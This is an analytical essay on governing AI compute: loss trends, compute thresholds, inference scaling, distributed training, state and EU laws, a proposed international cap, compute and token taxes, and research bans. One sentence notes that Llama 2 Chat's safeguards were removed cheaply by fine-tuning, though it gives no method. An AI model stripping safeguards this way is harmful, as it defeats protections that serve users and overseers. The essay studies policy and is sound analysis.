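The newest evidence comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, covers 13 of these models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

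Loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so this does not mean that efficiency improved seven times as fast. Effective compute is the amount of compute used multiplied by its efficiency. Under a standard scaling law, reducing loss by a given percentage requires multiplying effective compute by roughly the same factor each time. If OpenAI's effective compute had been tripling every year before February, a slope 7.1 times as steep would require it to grow by 3^7.1, or about 2,400-fold, a year, which more chips and better methods together can hardly have achieved.

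More likely, OpenAI's pretraining had been improving unusually slowly before the sudden drop in loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the drop to two years of accumulated research, repairs to pretraining, and computing power that OpenAI had not yet used. A company can release such a backlog only once. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the break in the trend is an artefact of measurement, which is possible because OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

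The data therefore make it risky to assume that the threefold rate still applies, though they are not enough to establish a new one. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks efficiency gains account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If that is right and the gains continue, limits on compute will cause a shorter delay than the older estimates imply.

### Harmful models that need little compute

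Some dangerous systems may never need a large cluster. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. At the utilisation assumed earlier, that much compute takes about 70,000 accelerator-hours and costs $190,000. A small company might be able to train a similar model designed to find new pathogens.

Changing an existing model takes even less compute. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safeguards from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining.

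A limit low enough to prevent such work would also stop much harmless university research. Sastry and colleagues accept this and recommend controls only on industrial-scale compute. They would leave small, specialised models to other rules and to defences developed with the most powerful models. For biological threats, a government can also require companies that make custom DNA to check their customers. This rule would apply however little compute went into designing the DNA.

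### Inference

A limit on training runs does not restrict what developers do with a finished model. Sastry and colleagues cite company figures from before ChatGPT, in which inference took 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021 and up to 90% of the work at Nvidia and Amazon. Those shares may no longer hold, since the leading labs now spend heavily on experiments. But the number of tokens large providers process has been growing about tenfold a year, and unless training grows as fast, inference will take a larger share.

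This trend weakens rules on training more than rules on chips, because an accelerator-hour spent answering questions is as rival as one spent on training. Serving a million coding agents takes tens of thousands of chips, and a cloud provider can refuse to supply them.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises the harder problem that a model trained below a compute threshold may come to match one trained above it, because developers can improve a model's answers by letting it work longer. A threshold that accounted for this would have to depend on how each customer used the model.

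Suppose a small model can match a large one by writing 10 million tokens before answering instead of 1,000. Epoch AI's rack of 72 GB200 chips produces about 400,000 tokens a second, so each answer would take 25 seconds and cost about $4.50. A criminal with one dangerous question could easily pay that. An organisation with a million such questions a day would need about 290 racks, or nearly 21,000 chips. Controlling large amounts of compute can therefore restrict mass use of a model, but not occasional misuse of a model that criminals can already get.

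Longer thinking also has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* says that a model like GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute without a lot of further research.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

Even accurate counts of compute may be a poor guide to danger. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Better data and training methods have let small models overtake much larger ones. For instance, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights easily outperforms Falcon with 180 billion.

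The number of weights is a poor guide to training compute, though. The usual estimate is 6 FLOP for each weight and each token of training text. Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon from about 3.5 trillion, so their totals are:

Llama 3: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Falcon: 6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3 had less than a twentieth of Falcon's weights but used about a fifth of its compute. The example still supports Hooker, because five times as much compute produced a worse model. But the exception is much smaller than the models' sizes suggest, and both models were far below the leading ones of the time. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

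Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but they defend it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine. A developer can calculate a training run's compute before starting it, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Tests of a model's abilities are more informative, but regulators can run them only once a model exists. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also accepts compute as a first filter but not as the measure of whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that cost and compute may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

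The case for using compute as a filter holds up fairly well against Hooker's criticism. If the filter flags a harmless model, the developer has to file a report and perhaps run some tests. A ban on all runs above the same compute threshold would do far more harm when it was wrong. Missing a dangerous model is a problem under either policy, and a filter that counts only pretraining compute now misses more than it used to.

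Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to leave out later training, partly because it usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. Since then, laboratories have greatly expanded reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

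The same difficulty affects pretraining loss, which OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed as a shared measure for AI developers. Loss reflects improvements in data and methods that a count of FLOP would miss. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so both companies have an interest in which measure the industry adopts.

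Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones that adjust to each year's models, and would combine several measures into an index of risk. Adjusting the threshold would at least keep the number of flagged models manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 will have passed 10²⁵. But a rule that always flags the top few per cent would flag some models even if all were safe, and would miss most of them if all became dangerous.

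### Training spread over many sites

Distributed training threatens the premise that outsiders can detect compute. If a developer can divide a run among many small data centres, none of them has to stand out. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* explains that proposed identity checks usually cover only customers who rent enough compute to train a large model. A developer that split a run among twenty providers might avoid these checks.

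Slow connections have made it difficult to train one model across several sites. Suppose the model has a trillion weights, and each site sends two bytes per weight after every training step. Sending those 2 terabytes takes about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. If the step itself takes ten seconds, the chips are idle nearly all the time. Newer methods let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. With one exchange every 500 steps, the sites compute for 83 minutes and then communicate for 27. The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which makes training somewhat less efficient.

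Large companies already train models across sites over fast private links. OpenAI said it trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, in several data centres at once, and Microsoft connected sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta later that year to work on single models. These runs are not hard to detect, because regulators know about such sites. They can be difficult to set up, however, and SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other data centres in 2026.

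Training runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller. INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, among the largest such runs known by early 2026, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

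Splitting a training run across sites does not reduce the accelerator-hours it needs. A hundred sites with 1,000 H100s each must supply the same 70 million hours as one site with 100,000, plus any time lost to slow connections. Rivalry therefore still limits the developer, and a regulator who adds up chips by owner or customer could still find the run, though one who only looks for large data centers could not. If distributed training improves, governments will have to rely more on sales records and on providers that share information, which costs more and reveals more about innocent customers.

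### The cost of exclusion

Exclusion is also incomplete and expensive, as the smuggling of chips into China has shown. A country that cannot buy chips has more reason to build its own, and if it succeeds, the government that blocked the sales loses its influence over that country's supply.

Sastry and colleagues also warn that reports on who uses which chips could expose private activities or leak trade secrets. A government that decides who may use compute could use this power against critics or on behalf of companies that lobby it. Sastry and colleagues recommend limiting controls to very large amounts of AI compute, reassessing them at least once a year, and letting courts review decisions. These safeguards would make the controls more acceptable, but they would also slow officials down.

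### Whether a refusal lasts longer than a secret

A cloud provider can keep refusing a customer accelerator-hours, but an algorithm remains available once it has leaked. Sastry and colleagues similarly note that the owner of a cluster can expel an intruder on discovery, whereas deleting a paper from a website does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

The contrast is accurate for the hours and the algorithm themselves, but accelerator-hours can also have permanent results. Suppose a provider discovers on day 30 that a customer is on a banned list, and closes the account. If the customer's training run took 29 days, the customer may already have the weights, and closing the account does not take them back. If the provider had closed the account on day 15, the customer would have had a half-trained model and needed millions more accelerator-hours elsewhere to finish it. A provider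 can therefore correct a mistake about who gets compute only until the training run ends.

A leaked algorithm loses competitive value as better ones appear. If methods improve threefold a year, a laboratory using two-year-old methods needs nine times as much compute to match one using the latest. Someone who relies on stolen methods therefore has to keep stealing to keep up, and a company can recover its lead after a leak by keeping its next discoveries secret. But the company cannot undo the access effect, and if the old method is enough to build something dangerous, that danger remains.

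Because leaks are permanent, companies have reason to work harder to prevent them, and some do. Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can see METR's main conclusions but cannot check much of the supporting evidence, so the secrecy that protects Anthropic's methods also makes the company harder to oversee.

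OpenAI took a different risk when it published its loss figures. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but judged shared safety standards more urgent. Competitors can learn from the figures how well OpenAI's models predict text, but not how to train a model that does as well.

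## Policies built on the difference: limits, taxes, competition and secrecy

So far, governments have used compute in law mainly to decide which developers must report on their models. Bolder proposals would cap how much compute anyone may use, tax it, reduce the control of the companies that own it, or restrict the research that lets developers do more with less of it. Rivalry matters a great deal to some of these policies and hardly at all to others.

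### Thresholds that trigger duties

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

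California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Davis Polk notes that both states count later training, such as fine-tuning, along with the original run. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's bill, the RAISE Act, imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to clarify it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

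The amendment brought the law closer to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York now decides which frontier developers are "large", and so face extra duties, by whether their annual revenue exceeds $500 million rather than by how much compute they use. A laboratory with billions from investors but little revenue could therefore train the world's largest model and still avoid the extra duties.

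Legislators also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $190 million at mid-October rental prices, so the maximum first fine would add about 0.5% to that. A company might rather pay the fine than publish something embarrassing. But complying is cheap too, since the main duty is to write and publish safety protocols, and a company that sells its models has a reputation to protect.

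These laws require someone to count operations, but they do not depend on compute being rival. If thirty companies each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, all thirty have duties, and none uses up another's allowance.

### Caps on training

A cap bans training runs above a set size instead of attaching duties to them. The most detailed draft of a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval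 from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

| Rule | Operations | Consequence | Cost of such a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties | $190 million |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Safety duties | $19 million |
| MIRI draft, upper limit | 10²⁴ | Ban | $1.9 million |
| MIRI draft, lower limit | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | $19,000 |

The upper limit is low by current standards. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, at about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, would fall just under it, while Falcon, at about 3.8 × 10²⁴, would exceed it. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will make each permitted run more productive.

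Inspectors cannot watch every training run in the world, but they can count chips. Under the draft, each country would register every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update the register every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners couldn't write off broken chips until officials had certified their destruction. Because a chip can be in only one place, the figures have to add up:

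chips made = chips registered + chips destroyed + chips in small permitted sets + chips missing

The missing chips limit how much secret computing anyone can do. Suppose factories have made the equivalent of 20 million H100s, and inspectors cannot account for 1% of them, or 200,000. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform:

200,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year

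That is enough for 2,500 runs at the draft's upper limit. Inspectors can therefore get a firm bound by adding up holdings, but the bound is useful only if the count is almost complete. Epoch AI's 90% range for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the uncertainty about smuggling alone is several times larger than the gap in this example.

No similar sum exists for an algorithm, because an inspector who finds 500 copies of a training method still can't tell whether there are more.

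The draft leaves the smallest clusters alone because they are too slow to matter much by themselves. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and five years to perform 10²⁴. Someone could try to combine many small clusters, so the draft also limits their memory and the speed of the connections between them.

There are other ways to enforce a cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", which would either keep chips from unauthorised developers or control the machines so that a large cluster runs only with permission. Sastry and colleagues consider physically limiting the connections between chips, since large training runs need fast connections and most inference does not. A country could then still use its chips to answer questions but not to train large models. They also discuss requiring several parties to jointly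 approve a risky run.

### Whether a cap would hold

A cap has to cover nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They propose using the excludability of chips to encourage countries to join. Members could buy accelerators and run existing models under supervision, while countries outside the agreement could not buy chips from members. This is a serious incentive because most of the supply chain is in a few countries that would probably join. It would weaken if China, or another country, built a complete supply chain and then left, so the draft agreement is stricter about selling chipmaking equipment than about selling chips.

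Existing models are harder to deal with. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. The draft only limits further training and doesn't try to recall these models.

It also leaves most inference unrestricted. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Leading laboratories now have AI do a growing share of their research, so that judgement is out of date. A cap agreed today would probably have to restrict what models do as well as how developers train them. According to the draft, controls on what models do would be more invasive. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for even the milder version, and suggest building up to it in stages.

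### Taxing compute and tokens

To collect a tax, a government must be able to measure what it is taxing and identify who should pay. Compute meets both conditions because few companies make advanced chips, and cloud providers already meter the hours they sell and can cut off customers who don't pay. Customers also cannot avoid the tax by copying an accelerator-hour. A tax on copies of an algorithm would be much harder to collect, since someone who has the code can make another copy without a sale for the tax office to record.

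*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on chips, cloud computing, data-centre electricity and tokens, among others. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on data centres' electricity use, apparently the first of its kind in the United States. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax laws with a simple majority, while most other AI rules need enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster.

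Three House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in August to pay for public jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. Large AI companies would pay either 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more, and both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A company that sells all its tokens at full price would pay the 3%. The token tax would be higher only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue, for instance because it gave many of them away.

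The bill treats open-weight models differently. The company running the model would pay the tax, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a press release from the office of the bill's main sponsor. Tax officials would have to judge why a company was running a model, which is much harder than measuring how much it uses the model.

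Who ends up paying a compute tax depends on how quickly supply can adjust. In the earlier auction, 150 users bid for 100 accelerators and the price settled at about $5 an hour. If the government charges the owners $1 an hour per accelerator, users still pay about $5, because the owners have the same 100 accelerators to rent out. The owners keep about $4, and all 100 accelerators stay in use.

Over several years, though, owners can choose how many accelerators to build. If each one costs $3 an hour over its life, owners would build 121 without the tax, because the 121st user is willing to pay no more than $3. With the tax, they would stop at 111, and everyone would pay $4. The tax would raise $111 an hour, but ten users willing to pay between $3.00 and $3.90 would go without. Together they would lose $4.50 an hour in benefit, after subtracting the cost of the machines.

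This is why many economists would rather tax what people consume than the machines that produce it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, recommend distinguishing AI services sold to final users from AI used as productive capital. In a longer working paper, Korinek and Lockwood write output as:

Y = A × K^γ × F^(1 − γ)

A is productivity, K is capital that people can make more of, and F is a fixed factor such as land. A tax on the normal return to K discourages saving, so there is less K later. A tax on F takes money from its owners without reducing the supply. Korinek and Lockwood warn against mistaking capital that is scarce only in the short run for a fixed factor. For example, the high rents on accelerators in 2026 looked like the rents on land, but factories were already making more accelerators.

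Their advice changes if AI systems eventually own most capital and reinvest what they earn, because a tax on human consumption would raise little revenue. In that model, the best yearly tax on the AI's capital is 1 − β, where β is the value people put on next year's consumption relative to this year's. With β at 0.96, the tax would be 4%.

### Relocation and the cost to useful work

Computing can move abroad more easily than most industries. An American company could rent accelerators in Canada and download the results in minutes. Faivre and Cen expect some companies to seek out the lowest taxes, and the Tax Foundation warns that taxes on data centres could drive AI investment overseas. Rivalry slows the move at first, because customers who leave need accelerators elsewhere, and others may already be using those. Rivalry does much less to stop companies from building their next data centre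 abroad.

A token tax can avoid much of this problem if governments charge it where the customer is. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a percentage charge on tokens at the point of sale, so that Greece or Argentina could collect revenue from models that run in Virginia. But the United States threatened tariffs over Europe's taxes on digital services, and might respond to a token tax the same way. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries adopt the tax together, which would make retaliation harder.

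Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers check the number of tokens. If a provider could not verify it from outside the model, the government would charge a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two steps are unsolved research problems. One difficulty is that a model may write thousands of reasoning tokens that neither the user nor the auditor sees. For most sales, however, a percentage tax requires only the invoice. Counting tokens matters more when a company gives them away or bundles them with something else.

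A company that runs an open-weight model on its own server receives no invoice for tokens. Irwin and colleagues would look for these companies through an international register of advanced chips, so their token tax would still need a way to count compute.

They compare their proposed token tax with a tax on FLOP. If a developer finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, the FLOP tax on those tokens falls by half, while the token tax stays the same. They count this in favour of the token tax, because the tokens still replace as much human work. A FLOP tax would also give developers another reason to find more efficient methods, which would lower electricity costs but weaken any cap on compute faster.

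Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax high enough to slow AI down shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably won't slow AI much. They also object that a compute tax discourages the training that improves models, and that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. They would rather tax income from capital more effectively. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) also objects to the economic costs of taxing compute.

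At low rates those costs look modest. The coding agents in the earlier example cost about $7 per user per day to run, so a 3% tax would add 21 cents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, according to Osmonbekov. But low rates raise little money. If all the world's 20 million H100 equivalents earned $2.74 an hour all year, they would bring in $480 billion, and a 3% tax would raise $14 billion. The US government alone collects more than $5 trillion a year. A small compute tax could pay for inspectors and some retraining, but it could not replace taxes on wages.

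Exempting business use, as Irwin and colleagues recommend, would protect productive work. It would also exempt most companies that replace staff with AI, even though the resulting loss of wage taxes is one of the main reasons Irwin and colleagues give for the tax. A broad consumption tax would still raise some revenue when those companies sold to the public, and that seems better than trying to identify which tokens replaced a worker.

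### Who holds AI compute

A company that controls a rival and excludable input can shut competitors out, and control of AI compute is concentrated. Five companies owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds around a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it in chips Google designs itself.

Who uses the compute is a separate question, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tries to answer for five leading laboratories:

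| Laboratory | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Mostly rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mostly rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

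OpenAI owns very little hardware, but it may have used more than any other laboratory, and its supply grew about 17-fold in two years. So concentrated ownership has not kept every newcomer out. But OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so its experience is weak evidence of what a start-up with $5 million can get. Anthropic rents accelerators from Google and SpaceX, which both compete with it. Either company could decline to renew a lease and give the accelerators to its own researchers.

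Epoch AI thinks the leading laboratories still use less than half of AI compute, although they may use a much larger share within a few years. If they do, they could keep growing as fast as they have only by getting manufacturers to produce far more chips or by taking more computing time from other users.

A competition authority could require large cloud companies to offer accelerators to outside laboratories on the same terms as to their own laboratories. The companies would lose more by this than by sharing an algorithm, because they can't use an accelerator for their own work while an outside laboratory is using it. They would then have less reason to build new data centres, so the rule would probably work best if it forbade discrimination between customers and let the market set the price.

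### Whether compute controls entrench the strong

Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of governing compute. A licensing system, for example, favours companies that can afford lawyers. Irwin and colleagues borrow the terms "Compute North" for the few rich countries that host advanced chips and "Compute South" for countries that have to rent them. Export rules and international caps could make this division permanent.

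Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would start as the only members of the governing council, each with a veto. Companies could keep running the big models they had already trained, but a newcomer could not train an equal one. The draft would therefore preserve the lead of the companies it was meant to restrain, at least until their models became obsolete or someone published a comparable model.

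Compute rules can also work against large companies. The American thresholds start at training runs costing about $190 million, so they exempt almost every small developer. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run would make the biggest cluster much less useful for training, since anyone with about $2 million could afford the largest legal run. But the owner of a million accelerators could still run far more copies of its existing models.

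Open weights and published methods offer some protection against concentration. The best open-weight models have been only a few months behind the best models overall, and a company can run a large one on a single rented server. If a cloud company refuses to serve a customer, the customer still has the model. But access to a model does not give everyone the means to use it on a large scale. Weights are non-rival, so a government with one server can use the same model as a government with a thousand, but the second can put about a thousand times as many copies to work on research, surveillance or cyberattacks.

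### Restricting research on algorithms

Because better methods weaken a cap on compute, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Article VIII of their draft covers research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, into training spread across unmonitored sites, and into better AI chips. An international body would classify such work as controlled or prohibited. Countries could not "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", a ban that explicitly includes teaching and publishing it.

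This policy relies on algorithms being non-rival and hard to exclude people from once they are public. Officials can't recall a published method if it turns out to be dangerous, so the draft tries to stop the research before there is anything to copy.

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for going this far. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the usual estimate, the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor shrinks by two thirds each year, until even home computers are large enough to matter. Progress can also come in jumps, such as the transformer, which by one estimate cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. And an approach other than deep learning might need so little compute that a cap would hardly affect it.

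Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the cap is 10²⁴. At threefold progress a year, a legal run would reach it in:

log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

If restrictions on research halved the pace of progress, so that the compute requirement fell by a factor of √3 a year, a 100-fold fall would take 8.4 years. Even a partly effective ban could therefore cause a long delay. But a single 7.2-fold improvement would shorten this by 3.6 years, and it might come from a small group unknown to inspectors.

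### Enforcing a ban by watching researchers

Inspectors cannot count copies of an idea, so under the draft they would track the people who might produce it. They would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers would get protection and asylum. Skill is rival, unlike an idea. Scher and colleagues estimate that only about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies.

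That is still far more than the few dozen cryptographers the NSA tried to manage in the 1970s. The number also depends on where officials draw the line, since about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on an alternative to deep learning without anyone noticing. They expect most researchers to obey the law and want steady jobs, which is probably true. They also point to a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

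The legal precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are less reassuring. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether that secrecy was constitutional. Scher and colleagues also cite export controls on cryptography, but British and American secrecy did not stop outsiders from discovering public-key encryption. They acknowledge that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work.

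A research ban would also do considerable harm even if everyone obeyed it. By Samuelson's reasoning, withholding a method is a pure loss unless it prevents some danger. Universities and poor countries would lose the most, because cheaper training helps them more than it helps a company with a million accelerators. A ban would also hinder safety researchers, because studying how training goes wrong may also reveal how to make it work better.

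The draft exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, if it doesn't advance general capabilities. In practice, applied and general research are hard to separate. Google's researchers introduced the transformer mainly as a better way to translate between languages, and a panel reading their proposal in 2016 might well have approved it as an application.

Whether the ban is worth this loss depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it, and that a private company in sole control of a superintelligence would threaten freedom more than inspectors would. Anyone who accepts those premises has a strong reason to restrict at least the most dangerous work, but people who think the risk is far lower, or who expect secret state projects to continue anyway, would see little benefit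 in giving up open science. In the draft, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with limits on publication and funding, which would be easier to reverse than criminal penalties.

AI systems that do research make enforcement harder still. A human expert can work on one project at a time, but a laboratory can run thousands of copies of a research model from the same file. Inspectors who track 5,000 people would miss these copies. To detect them, the inspectors would have to find out what the accelerators were computing, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model.
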